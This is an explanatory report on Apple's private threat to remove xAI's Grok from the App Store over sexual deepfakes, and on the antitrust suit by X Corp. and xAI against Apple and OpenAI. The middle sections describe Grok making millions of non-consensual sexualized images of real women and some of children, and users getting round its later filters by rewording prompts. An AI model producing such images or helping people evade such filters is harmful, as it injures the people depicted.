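# Apple's threat to remove Grok from the App Store and xAI's antitrust lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI

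## Who are the parties, and what does Apple control on the iPhone?

In August 2025 two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp. and xAI, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Texas. They alleged that Apple had unlawfully favoured OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, on the iPhone and held back xAI's rival chatbot, Grok. In January 2026 Apple privately warned xAI that it could remove Grok from the App Store, the iPhone's app marketplace, because Grok was producing sexual deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered sexual images of real people) without those people's consent. Musk's companies settled with Apple in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and the claims against OpenAI remain.

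| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | Apple and OpenAI announce that ChatGPT will work inside Siri and other iPhone features |
| March 2025 | xAI's parent company buys X Corp. |
| 25 August 2025 | X Corp. and xAI sue Apple and OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Apple privately warns xAI that it may remove Grok |
| 2 February 2026 | News breaks that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, is buying xAI, and X with it |
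| April 2026 | Apple's warning becomes public |
| May 2026 | A California jury rejects a separate suit by Musk against OpenAI |
| 8 June 2026 | Apple announces Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant |
| July 2026 | xAI takes the name SpaceXAI |
| September 2026 | Musk's companies settle with Apple |
| March 2027 | Jury trial of the claims against OpenAI, in Fort Worth |

The trial date comes from Reuters reporting cited in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), an article by the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻. The judge is Mark Pittman of the Northern District of Texas.

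### The companies

X Corp. runs the social network X, formerly Twitter. xAI, named in the court papers as X.AI LLC, is Musk's AI company. Its main product, Grok, answers typed or spoken requests and makes and edits images. People can use Grok through its own app, on the web or inside X.

The two plaintiffs, X Corp. and xAI, already had the same parent company when they sued. According to their *Complaint* (2025), X.AI Holdings Corp., the ultimate parent of xAI, acquired X Corp. in March 2025. News reports usually say that xAI bought X, though strictly the holding company was the buyer. SpaceX then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. The purchase included both plaintiffs because the holding company owned both the AI business and the social network. xAI was a weak business compared with SpaceX. Bloomberg's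 *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described billions of dollars of debt, little revenue and growing attention from regulators after Grok spread sexualized images.

The business that sued as xAI has gone by several names since its ownership changed. Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the first change in July 2026, five months after the merger. Coverage of the September settlement, such as Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, therefore uses a name that is not in the original complaint. On 4 October Musk posted that he would rename the unit again, to SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the post to President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Usage since then is mixed. In late November 华尔街见闻 called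 the plaintiff SpaceX Super Intelligence but still gave the case name as X Corp and SpaceXAI v OpenAI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Musk founded the company in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and others. He left its board in 2018, a year before it began to set up a for-profit business. In a separate lawsuit, he accused OpenAI of abandoning its founding purpose of benefiting humanity, and lost before a jury in Oakland in May 2026. OpenAI has also sued Musk for harassment, and on the day the Texas case was filed, it described that case as more harassment (Liedtke, 2025, *Musk sues Apple and OpenAI, accusing them of being 'monopolists'*). This history may bias how each side publicly describes the other.

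Apple makes the iPhone, writes its operating system, iOS, and runs the App Store. Its own assistant, Siri, was on the iPhone long before ChatGPT existed. Apple and OpenAI are partners, but their partnership may become strained. OpenAI recruited Jony Ive, a former Apple designer, to oversee work on an AI device that many analysts thought could eventually challenge the iPhone, according to Liedtke.

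### App Review

Apple checks every app and app update against its rules before allowing it into the App Store, a process called App Review. Apple can reject a submission or later remove an app it had accepted.

Apple can reject an app for many mundane reasons. *App Store search*, an Apple guide for developers, warns that the company may reject an app filed under irrelevant categories, and that misused keywords are a common reason for rejection. For example, a developer may not use a competitor's app name as a keyword to appear in searches for that app. Other rules cover what an app shows or lets people do, and the warning about Grok concerned rules of this kind.

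Removal is a heavy sanction because new users can no longer download the app, and the developer can no longer send updates through the store to people who already have it. If Apple had removed Grok, iPhone owners could still have used it on the web, and also inside X unless Apple had acted against the X app too.

App Review also gives Apple some control over when new features are released, because a slow review delays a feature even if Apple eventually approves it. Musk's companies complain of such delays and of unfair rankings.

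### Charts and editorial features

An app's position in the App Store affects how many people come across it. The charts rank the most popular apps, and Apple's staff choose the apps for editorial lists such as "Must-Have Apps".

Complaints about editorial features differ from complaints about chart rankings. If Grok is missing from an editorial feature, someone at Apple chose other apps. Apple does not deny this, so the dispute is whether the choice was fair or lawful. Chart positions should follow from what users do, so accusing Apple of cheating there means accusing it of altering the count or writing a formula that favors its partner.

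Apple has published little that would help an outsider test such a claim. Apple's *Learn more about search results and ranking* lists the factors it considers for "app ranking and discoverability": the number and quality of ratings and reviews, downloads, the launch date, and how relevant an app's title, text, keywords and categories are. The guide for developers lists much the same factors. Both documents deal mainly with search, and neither gives a formula for the charts, the weight of any factor or the period over which Apple counts downloads. Someone who sees ChatGPT above Grok on a chart therefore cannot check from public figures whether the ranking is honest and would need Apple's internal records.

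An app that does well on a chart or with Apple's editors can also appear in the Search tab, which suggests apps before a user types anything. Apple chooses these suggestions by "algorithmic relevance, App Store editorial curation and top charts". Developers can also buy exposure through advertisements, which Apple marks with the word "Ad".

### The chatbot inside the operating system

Apple also decides which company's chatbot, if any, to build into iOS, through a deal with that company. A developer cannot get this place by submitting a good app or climbing the App Store charts.

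Apple chose OpenAI as its partner in 2024. On 10 June, Apple presented Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, which included a ChatGPT integration. Apple (2024) and OpenAI (2024) both said that Siri could use ChatGPT when that would help, after asking the user, and would then present the answer itself. ChatGPT would also be available in Writing Tools, the feature that drafts and rewrites text across apps. It would be free to use without an account.

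Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, describes how the integration works. It is off until the phone's owner turns it on. After that, a request that names ChatGPT ("Ask ChatGPT to write a poem") goes straight to OpenAI. For other requests, Apple's software judges whether ChatGPT might have something useful to offer, and if so, Siri asks permission before sending anything. Apple's 2024 announcement had promised that users would be asked before any question went to ChatGPT, but by the end of 2025 this was a default that users could turn off in the settings. Photos and files are treated more strictly. OpenAI's current guide, *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, says that on version 26 of Apple's software Siri still asks before sending them.

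Along with the request and any attachments, OpenAI receives the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the phone's IP address, the number that identifies its internet connection, and passes on an approximate location instead. What OpenAI may do with the request depends on whether the user has signed in:

| | Without a ChatGPT account | Signed in to a ChatGPT account |
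|---|---|---|
| Storing requests | OpenAI may not, unless the law requires it | OpenAI may, under its own policies and the user's settings |
| Training its models on them | OpenAI may not | OpenAI may, under its own policies and the user's settings |

These terms matter to the lawsuit because X Corp. and xAI argue that prompts from iPhones help OpenAI improve ChatGPT, which draws in more users and so more prompts. According to Apple's description of the terms, OpenAI can train only on requests from people who have signed in. Apple does not disclose in that description how many people have done so.

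Hardware also limits the integration's reach, because Apple Intelligence runs only on the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and models from the iPhone 16 onward. Anyone whose iPhone could run the apps could install ChatGPT or Grok from the App Store and use either one directly. But the 2024 arrangement did not let users replace ChatGPT with Grok as the chatbot to which Siri passes questions.

The arrangement has since changed. In March, MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) described a plan to let users direct requests to a chatbot of their choice in iOS 27, which would end OpenAI's exclusive place. In June, Apple announced Siri AI, which can answer questions "on virtually any topic" with information from the web. The press release, Apple (2026), does not mention ChatGPT. Siri can now handle alone much of what it once passed to OpenAI. According to OpenAI,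 users of the new Siri must ask for ChatGPT explicitly, cannot switch off the confirmation, and find ChatGPT in a settings menu called Extensions. In September, AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported code in test versions of iOS 27 that would let users replace Siri AI with another company's chatbot. The menu and the code both fit the plan MacRumors described, but neither shows that Apple has given Grok a place.

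### The antitrust ideas, with an example

US antitrust law allows a company to be big and usually lets it choose its own suppliers. But a powerful company can break the law by using those choices to keep rivals out. Four terms recur in the case, and an invented example shows how they relate.

Suppose the cafés in a town spend $10,000 a month on coffee beans, $7,000 of it with one roaster, Northside. The town's largest café chain spends $3,000 a month on beans and signs a contract to buy them only from Northside.

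A court would first define the relevant market, the set of competing products within which it measures a company's power. If that market is coffee beans, Northside has 70 percent. But suppose the cafés spend another $10,000 on tea, and Northside persuades the court that tea competes with coffee. Its share drops to 35 percent even though its sales haven't changed, which is why lawyers fight hard over market definition.

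The contract with the chain is an exclusive dealing agreement, in which one side agrees not to deal with the other's rivals. Such agreements are common and often harmless, because the chain may get a better price or a steadier supply. They become unlawful when they close off too much of the market. The share closed to rivals is called the foreclosure. Here it is $3,000 of $10,000, or 30 percent, but it falls to 15 percent if the market includes tea. US courts apply no fixed cut-off, though they have often looked for about 40 percent or more. They also consider how long the contract lasts, how easily the chain could leave it, and whether other roasters can reach the same coffee drinkers another way, such as through the café next door.

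Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits monopolization, which means gaining or keeping monopoly power by conduct that shuts out rivals. Northside's 70 percent share is lawful if people buy its coffee because they like it, but it may be unlawful if Northside keeps that share by keeping new roasters out of the cafés they would need to grow.

In the Texas case, OpenAI is roughly in Northside's position and Apple in the café chain's, except that Musk's companies call Apple a monopolist too, in smartphones. The Grok app is something like the café next door. How much the ChatGPT integration forecloses depends on how many people would have used Grok through Siri but did not bother to open the app. It also depends on whether a court measures them against all chatbot use or a smaller part of it.

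## What did Apple do about Grok's sexual deepfakes in January 2026?

Apple kept Grok in the App Store throughout January 2026. It privately rejected an updated version of the app twice, warning the second time that it could remove Grok, and then approved a later version. The public learned of this only in April, when NBC News reported on a letter Apple had sent to three US senators on 30 January.

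### What Grok was producing

Grok has an account on X, where it altered photos at users' request and posted the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

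To estimate how many were sexual, the New York Times reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, all from the first week of January. One model identified images of women, the other classified images as sexual or not, and people then checked a selection by hand. The reporters concluded that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualized images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, reached a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualized images, partly because it also counted men and children. It classed about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, meaning that they showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It then applied that share to the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days, according to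 Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which CCDH estimated more than 23,000 in all. Because that estimate rests on only 101 cases, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. But CCDH's is not the only estimate. The Times's figure works out at about 8,300 images an hour. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a separate 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analyzed more than 20,000 images and found that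 53 percent showed people in minimal attire.

These are counts of sexualized images, some of which may not be sexual deepfakes. A researcher usually can't tell from a picture whether the person in it exists or agreed to it. The counts also cover only images that Grok's account posted on X. They exclude images people made privately on Grok's website or in the Grok app, which is the app Apple threatened to remove.

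### The senators' demand

On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the images. Wyden's office announced the letter in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, which also cited researchers who had linked the Grok app itself to more than 70 sexualized images of children since August.

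The senators cited Google's ban on apps that let users create or share content that facilitates the exploitation of children. They also cited Apple's bans on "offensive" or "just plain creepy" content and on overtly sexual or pornographic material.

Those rules did not require Apple to remove the apps as clearly as the senators suggested. The November edition of Apple's *App Review Guidelines* (2025) defines pornographic material as "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" meant to arouse. A picture of a woman in a bikini would probably fall outside that definition, even if Grok had made it from her photo against her will. The phrase "just plain creepy" would easily cover it, but leaves the decision to Apple's taste. Apple admits this in the same document, where it borrows a Supreme Court justice's line, "I'll know it when I see it", to describe the limits of acceptable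 content.

Guideline 1.2 requires apps with user-generated content to have a way to filter objectionable material, a way to report it, a way to block abusive users and published contact details. Apple may remove an app without notice if people use it "primarily" for pornography, bullying or the objectification of real people. That would be hard to show for X, which people use for much else. For the Grok app, it would depend on how people use the app in private, which only xAI can measure. Apple could have justified removing either app under its rules, but they also left room for a warning.

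The senators also compared Grok with ICEBlock and Red Dot, apps for tracking US immigration officers' operations. Apple and Google had removed such apps quickly after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. According to CyberScoop's *Dems pressure Google, Apple to drop X app*, the senators said that these apps, unlike Grok, had not created or hosted harmful or illegal content.

Finally, the senators warned that inaction over Grok would undermine Apple's defence in court of its control over iPhone apps. Apple bases that defence partly on the claim that App Review keeps users safer than direct downloads would. Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog *Daring Fireball*, thought this was a good point to press. He asked whether the two companies enforce the plain language of their rules or go by whims and "shifting political winds".

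### Apple's steps, from its own letter

Apple replied to the senators on 30 January. The longest published extract is in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, which draws on NBC's report. Apple wrote that it had contacted the teams behind both apps after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. It had found both in breach of its guidelines and told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation. Its dealings with each app then went as follows:

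| Stage | X | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Apple finds violations and demands a moderation plan | Apple finds violations and demands a moderation plan |
| First Grok update | | Apple rejects it because the changes do not go far enough |
| Next submissions | Apple decides that X has "substantially resolved its violations" | Apple rejects Grok again and warns that it could remove the app |
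| Later Grok submission | | Apple approves it because Grok has "substantially improved" |

Grok's developer therefore submitted at least three versions: one that Apple rejected, one that it rejected with the removal warning, and one that it approved. Some reports shorten this sequence. According to the subheading of The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple approved the second submission, but the article itself gives the full sequence.

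Reports also differ on which rule Apple applied. The Next Web cited the ban on "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content, while MacRumors later linked the threat to guideline 1.2, which covers user-generated content. Apple's demand for a moderation plan fits guideline 1.2 better, but Apple may have relied on both.

Rejecting an update is a mild sanction because the previous version stays in the store. People could still download and use Grok throughout these exchanges. App Review is also a limited check on an app like Grok, because xAI generates the images on its own servers and can tighten or loosen what the app will produce without sending Apple a new version. Apple's approval in January was therefore weak evidence of how Grok would behave in March.

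Apple moved fairly fast. The surge began on 31 December, and the date of the letter shows that Apple had approved a new version of Grok by 30 January. The complaints, the demand for a plan, both rejections and the approval therefore all happened within about a month. The removal warning could have lasted for only part of that time, and it had ended before Apple told the senators about it. The published extracts don't date the separate steps, so Apple may have contacted xAI before or after the senators wrote.

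### How the steps fit xAI's public changes

xAI and X announced several restrictions that month, which looked confusing at the time. Apple's letter may explain some of them. Neither company has said which change answered which of Apple's demands, so the last column of this table is inference.

| Public change | What it left open | Possible match in Apple's review |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January: X limits Grok's image tools to paying users | Some users still reported free access on X and on Grok's website | The update that Apple rejected as insufficient (weak) |
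| 14 January: X stops its Grok account from making images of real people in revealing clothing | Grok's app and website | X passes while Grok fails (fairly strong) |
| January: blocks on image generation in certain jurisdictions | The rest of the world | None obvious |

The second row fits best. On 22 January, a week after X's new limits, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account on X was largely ignoring requests for bikinis, though it still made images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Grok app and website still let people generate sexual content in private. Apple also distinguished between the two products, approving X and rejecting Grok. If the 14 January restrictions satisfied Apple about X, the removal warning came after that date. If Apple approved Grok because the app had changed, the approval probably came in the last eight or nine days of January.

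The link to the paid-users rule is weaker because that rule covered images on X, while Apple rejected an update to the Grok app. The regional blocks look more like a response to governments, since Apple's content rules are broadly the same everywhere.

Apple's threat was one of several pressures over Grok's sexual deepfakes, though it was probably the one aimed most directly at the Grok app. By 9 January, Britain's communications regulator had urgently contacted X, the British prime minister had said that a ban was among the options, and the European Union had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several countries asked for internal data, introduced new rules or threatened to suspend X and Grok. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* therefore goes too far in calling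 Apple "the instigator of the changes".

### Had Grok "substantially improved"?

Apple wrote that X had "substantially resolved" its violations, but only that Grok had "substantially improved", which means Grok could still have been breaking the rules. Apple has not explained how it tested Grok or how many harmful images it would tolerate.

Journalists who tested Grok soon after X announced its curbs found large gaps in them. In early February, the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported the results of a Reuters test. Grok's public account produced fewer sexualized images than before, but the chatbot still made them, even when reporters told it that the people shown did not consent. A reporter at The Verge uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. It did so for free in the Grok app, on its website and through the chatbot on X, according to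 Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

In April, on the same day as its report on Apple's letter, NBC also reported that it had documented dozens of cases over the previous month in which Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent. The next day the campaign group NCOSE (2026) described the findings as "dozens of AI-generated sexual images and videos". Some users had got past the restrictions by rewording their prompts. Images of women in bikinis had become harder to get, but users could get images of women in towels, sports bras, skintight Spider-Woman outfits or bunny costumes.

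NBC also found that far fewer such images were appearing on X than in January. Its "dozens" are cases its journalists came across, so they are a minimum and can't be compared with the January estimates, which came from samples and statistical models. A search of public posts would also miss images that people made in the Grok app and kept to themselves. NBC's evidence therefore shows a large fall and a continuing failure on X, but it is much less useful for judging whether Apple was right to approve the Grok app.

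X told NBC in a statement that it and xAI "strictly prohibit users from generating non-consensual explicit deepfakes" and from using their tools to undress real people. It said the companies continuously monitor public usage, analyze evasion attempts in real time, frequently update their models and filter prompts. But a picture of a real woman in a towel, made without her consent, may not count as "explicit", and monitoring "public usage" would not catch what people do privately in the app.

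Grok's website was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women after that statement, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI and X did not answer questions about the material, but it disappeared from the site soon afterwards, and X took down posts that linked to it.

### How Apple treated other "nudify" apps

Many smaller apps in the App Store, usually called "nudify" apps, can also produce sexual deepfakes. How Apple treated them is a rough test of whether it gave Grok special treatment.

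The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a research group run by the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, searched Apple's and Google's app stores that January. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) counted 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could easily make sexualized images of women without their consent. People had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times in total, and the apps had brought in $117 million, of which Apple and Google take a cut. TTP and the broadcaster CNBC contacted Apple about the findings. Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026) reported that within about a week Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI 'nudify' apps*, also citing CNBC, put the number at 24.

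TTP tried again in April by searching the stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". Campaign for Accountability's second *TTP Report* (2026) listed 46 apps from Apple's store and 49 from Google's, and in TTP's tests about 40 percent of them could show women nude or scantily clad. When a TTP researcher typed "AI NS", the App Store suggested "image to video ai nsfw", and several nudify apps appeared among the top ten results. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven, according to Bloomberg figures in IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

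Apple has made further removals since, and again they often followed pressure from outside:

- In July it removed several nudify apps after legal action accused it of letting such tools stay in the store, as Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.
- In August it pulled an app for making pornographic deepfakes that had been running advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to Mendes (2026), in *Apple pulls AI 'nudify' app promoted in Meta ads*.
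- By early November it had removed 19 apps that hid deepfake tools behind ordinary features to get past App Review, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reported.
- Later that month it removed Talkie, a chatbot companion app, over sexual content, according to AppleInsider's *AI chatbot companion app Talkie pulled from Apple App Store after investigation* (2026).

### Was Apple too quiet and too lenient?

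AppleInsider argued that Apple would have removed any other developer's app "without question" for a similar flood of sexual deepfakes, and that it held back because of Musk's money and influence in government. According to heise's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*, critics also say Apple would have enforced its rules more consistently against a lone developer or a startup.

TTP's findings support only part of this. Apple doesn't remove small developers' apps without question, since dozens stayed in the store until a watchdog and journalists complained. Even after receiving TTP's January findings, Apple left about 20 of the 47 apps in place. It seems to be slow to act with everyone. Once it did act, many small apps disappeared within days, while Grok's developer got several attempts to fix its app, which stayed in the store throughout.

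A defender of Apple could answer that Grok differs from apps that exist mainly to undress people. Removing that feature would leave little of such an app, and guideline 1.2 lets Apple remove the app without notice. Grok also answers questions, writes text and makes harmless pictures, so demanding changes is a reasonable first step. A threat can also achieve more than a removal. If Apple had removed the app, Grok would still have worked on the web, and xAI would have had less reason to listen to Apple.

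This defence is reasonable for early January but weaker for the end of the month. By then Apple had rejected Grok twice, and the version it approved improved on the problem without fully solving it. Apple also showed by removing Talkie that it will remove a chatbot with ordinary uses, although it did so ten months later, under stricter rules. A fair comparison would need to show whether Apple gave small developers the same warnings and chances as xAI. In a letter to Cook on 1 April, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked how many nudify apps Apple had found by itself and what it had done about each group of them. Answers to those questions would partly show whether it did.

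Suspicions about Apple's motives are harder to test. Musk's companies were suing Apple at the time, which could have made Apple more cautious or more severe toward Grok, and the letter doesn't show which.

App Review is normally private between Apple and the developer, and that privacy may have made it easier for xAI to give way. But whatever Apple's motive for staying silent, parents and other users had no way of knowing that Apple was still offering the Grok app for download after judging that it broke Apple's own safety rules.

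### Google's response, and what has changed since April

It is unclear whether Google ever warned xAI. Google made no comment when the senators wrote, and iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* noted in April that neither Google nor Apple had publicly shared a reply to them. NBC obtained Apple's letter, but no comparable account from Google has come to light. Google's written rules were more specific than Apple's and expressly banned apps "that claim to undress people", but that wording fits small apps that advertise such a feature better than it fits Grok.

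The guidelines Apple issued on 6 February, a week after its letter, added nothing about AI-made sexual images to the sections on objectionable and user-generated content. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* still read that way in April. Apple tightened its rules on 8 June by extending guideline 1.2, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policies, published the old and new text side by side. When Apple finds forbidden content, it will now ask the developer to remove it and submit a plan for complying with the rule. Depending on the response, Apple may remove the app from the store until the developer can show improvement.

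That is close to how Apple had handled Grok, asking for a plan first and keeping removal as a later option. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) linked the new rules to Grok. The new text also makes "egregious or repeated behavior" grounds for immediate removal. If Grok produced images on the January scale again, Apple would find it harder to cite its own rules as a reason for patience.

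In October Apple changed the guidelines again, this time to target apps that create sexual images without consent and use bait-and-switch tactics to pass review, according to AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026). AiSeek's *Apple Updates App Store Review Guidelines* (2026) reports that developers must now actively prevent, look for and remove such images, and that a new rule, 2.5.19, forbids them to add undisclosed features after Apple has approved an app. The new rule partly addresses the weakness in App Review that Grok exposed, because it covers what an app does after approval, but Apple still has to notice that the app has changed.

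Neither Apple nor Google has removed Grok. On 3 December, Sherman (2026) of the women's rights group UltraViolet complained in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that both stores still offered it. Sherman cited a later TTP investigation that put the companies' combined revenue from nudify apps, including Grok, at $3.9 billion, about 32 times the lifetime revenue of the apps TTP had listed in April. The later figure probably includes all spending on general-purpose apps like Grok, and most of that spending may have nothing to do with deepfakes.

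## What do Musk's companies accuse Apple and OpenAI of?

Musk's companies sued Apple and OpenAI more than four months before Apple rejected Grok in January 2026. Their complaint, *X Corp. v. Apple* (No. 4:25-cv-00914-P), mainly accuses the two companies of keeping rivals too small to compete by making ChatGPT the only chatbot inside the iPhone's operating system. It also makes a lesser accusation that Apple used the App Store against Grok and X.

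### Musk's posts before the suit

Musk first attacked the ChatGPT integration over privacy. On 10 June 2024, the day it was announced, he posted that he would ban Apple devices from his companies if Apple built OpenAI's technology into its operating system. He called such integration "an unacceptable security violation". Visitors would have to leave their devices in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. As Pringle (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says he'll lock iPhones in an electromagnetic cage*, he also wrote that Apple had "no clue" what would happen to users' data once OpenAI had it. When someone on X asked for a Grok phone, he replied, "we might need to do that". None of the posts Pringle quoted accused Apple of shutting out competitors.

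Musk made that accusation 14 months later. His main post went up at 9:07 p.m. on 11 August 2025, according to a court brief by OpenAI (2026), though some reports give 12 August, probably because of time zones. He wrote that Apple's behaviour left OpenAI as the only AI company able to top the App Store, called this "an unequivocal antitrust violation" and promised immediate legal action. Fortune's *Musk says he's suing Apple for not featuring X and Grok* (2025) reports that in another post that evening he asked why Apple kept X and Grok out of its "Must Have" section and whether it was "playing politics". Apple replied that the store was "designed to be fair and free of bias". SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Apple and OpenAI over alleged anticompetitive practices* (2025) notes that X users pointed out that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had briefly topped the chart earlier that year.

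The complaint, filed two weeks after the August posts, is mostly about the ChatGPT integration, which neither post mentioned. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray summarized the claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) while handling a dispute over evidence. His summary does not mention App Store charts or editorial features.

### How the integration is supposed to do harm

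The theory of harm starts with a feature of Siri and ends with the future of the smartphone:

1. Apple builds only ChatGPT into iOS.
2. Prompts that people send through Siri, Writing Tools and the camera therefore go to OpenAI and to no other chatbot company.
3. OpenAI uses them to improve ChatGPT, which attracts more users, who send more prompts.
4. Rivals such as Grok can't get enough prompts, users or investment to catch up.
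5. Super apps built on those rival chatbots never become good enough to replace what the iPhone does.
6. Apple keeps its alleged monopoly in smartphones, and OpenAI keeps its own in chatbots.

X Corp. and xAI call the deal exclusive. Apple had integrated no other chatbot by August 2025, and it did not let xAI integrate Grok when xAI asked. Google's chief executive had testified that Google could not reach an agreement because Apple had decided on ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also competed for the deal and lost. These facts are consistent with a contract that forbids Apple to add a second chatbot, but only the contract could show whether it does. Apple may instead have picked one supplier first and remained free to add others, which would be much easier to defend in court.

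The claim that prompts improve chatbots has better support. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, testified that the more people use it, "especially for niche things", the more OpenAI can improve it. The complaint also quotes a blog post in which the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US agencies that enforce antitrust law, warned that an early leader in generative AI could gain a lasting advantage this way.

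But neither source shows how much training data OpenAI gets from iPhones. OpenAI can train only on requests from iPhone users who are signed in to a ChatGPT account, so if few people sign in, it gets little training data no matter how many questions Siri passes on. Fortune (2024) reported a broader assurance from Apple, that OpenAI would not train its models on Apple users' data.

OpenAI could still gain from the integration without any training data. Someone who gets ChatGPT's answers through Siri has less reason to download another chatbot, and Musk's companies argue that the integration also works as an endorsement by Apple. They admit that iPhone owners can use Grok in a browser or as an app, but argue that no app or setting would make Siri answer with Grok, so Grok cannot compete for people who ask Siri out of habit. This argument is more convincing than the one about training because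 it does not depend on what OpenAI does with the requests.

Musk's companies also ask why both defendants would give up money. OpenAI usually charges for integrations, because every prompt uses computing power, but it supplies ChatGPT to Apple for free. Apple gave up a possible share of revenue from other chatbots. Antitrust lawyers look for such sacrifices because a company may accept a loss now if it expects to earn more once its rivals are weaker. But OpenAI's sacrifice has an innocent explanation, since a place on hundreds of millions of devices is valuable advertising.

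Apple's sacrifice is harder to judge because the complaint is inconsistent about what Apple earns from OpenAI. It alleges in one paragraph that the companies have already agreed on how to share their profits, but two paragraphs later it alleges that Apple aims to reach such an agreement.

The timing also limits how much harm the integration can have done. Musk's companies accept that ChatGPT was the largest chatbot before Apple chose it, so the integration could have helped OpenAI keep its lead but not gain it. Apple released the integration to the public in December 2024, about eight months before the suit. To show that even a short period matters, the complaint cites OpenAI's own objection that a six-month halt in its AI development would give competitors enough time to catch up.

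### Why would Apple want to protect OpenAI?

X Corp. and xAI allege that Apple fears super apps because people who could message, pay and shop in one app that works the same on any phone would have less reason to buy an iPhone. According to the companies, Apple's services chief, Eddy Cue, has worried that AI might do to the iPhone what the iPhone did to Nokia's phones, and Apple has long feared a market in which "all that matters is who has the cheapest hardware". X and xAI say they are building super apps and that Apple slows them down by limiting Grok's growth.

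JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* linked the suit to *United States v. Microsoft*, a 2001 appeals court ruling. Microsoft had hindered Netscape's web browser, which might eventually have made Windows less important by letting programs run on any computer. The court asked whether excluding a young threat was reasonably capable of helping Microsoft keep its monopoly, and did not require proof that Netscape would have succeeded. If the Texas court took the same approach, Musk's companies would not need to prove that X or Grok would have replaced the iPhone.

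But Microsoft was not promoting Netscape, whereas Apple put ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, in front of everyone with a recent iPhone. Fortune (2025) observed that the suit does not mention that OpenAI poses just as much of a threat to Apple. If chatbots can grow into super apps, ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. The complaint's explanation is that Apple and OpenAI expect to keep profiting from each other's monopolies. Apple would then have to trust OpenAI not to compete with the iPhone, which is doubtful because OpenAI is working on its own device. This is probably the weakest part of the theory, but the claim that OpenAI gained an unfair advantage over other chatbots could succeed without it.

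Antitrust law also requires harm to competition, which usually means that buyers pay more or get something worse. Musk's companies say that people get chatbots with fewer features and pay more for phones because they can't easily switch to a cheaper phone with a good super app. They also cite OpenAI strategy documents in which the price of ChatGPT Plus (which the complaint mistakenly calls "Pro") rises from $20 to $44 a month by 2029. The increase suggests that OpenAI expects to be able to charge more, but it might also expect to have a much better product.

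### The two markets

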